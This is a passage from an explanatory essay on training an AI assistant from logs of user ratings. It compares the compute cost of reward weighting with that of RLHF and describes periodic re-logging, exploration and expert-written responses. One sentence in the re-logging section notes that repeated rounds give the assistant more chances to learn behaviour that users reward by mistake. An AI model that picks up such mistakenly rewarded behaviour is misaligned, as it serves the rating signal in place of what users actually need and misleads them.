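Lu and colleagues don't measure how much compute their approach saved. The best available figures are still those for VAR, which ran four to five times faster than GRPO. Total compute also depends on the number of examples. One pass over the company's log would process ten million responses, whereas RLHF might need only tens of thousands of prompts. Reward weighting would use much less compute than RLHF on the same number of prompts, but a company that needs its entire log to overcome noise could lose much of this advantage.

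### Collecting new logs

In periodic re-logging, the company retrains on ratings of each newly deployed model. This is a compromise between training once and training online, because each round is offline but the data change as the model improves. Tang and colleagues point out that an offline method whose data are repeatedly refreshed is in effect an online one.

The better answer that made up 1% of the log rises to 7% of the model's answers after one round at λ = 1, and to 36%, 80% and 97% after further rounds. One round at λ = 0.25 would also reach 97%, but would rely on about ten ratings of that answer per 1,000 records. With re-logging, the second log contains about 70 copies of it, the third about 360 and the fourth about 800. If the first ten ratings were high by chance, the ratings in the second log would probably show this before the model had changed much. But repeated rounds also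 give the assistant more opportunities to learn behaviour that users reward by mistake.

The rounds probably don't have to be very frequent. Tang and colleagues shuffled the data from their online runs so that the policy trained on outdated responses. Performance stayed the same with slight shuffling and dropped significantly only with heavier shuffling. These runs used IPO, and the results don't show how many days or weeks can pass between rounds.

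Re-logging can't increase the share of an answer that the deployed model never gives. The company could make the assistant's responses more random for a small fraction of traffic and store their probabilities, although some users would get worse answers. For answers that this randomness is unlikely to produce, the company could have a stronger model or a human expert respond to a few thousand prompts, and add those responses to the log once users have rated them.
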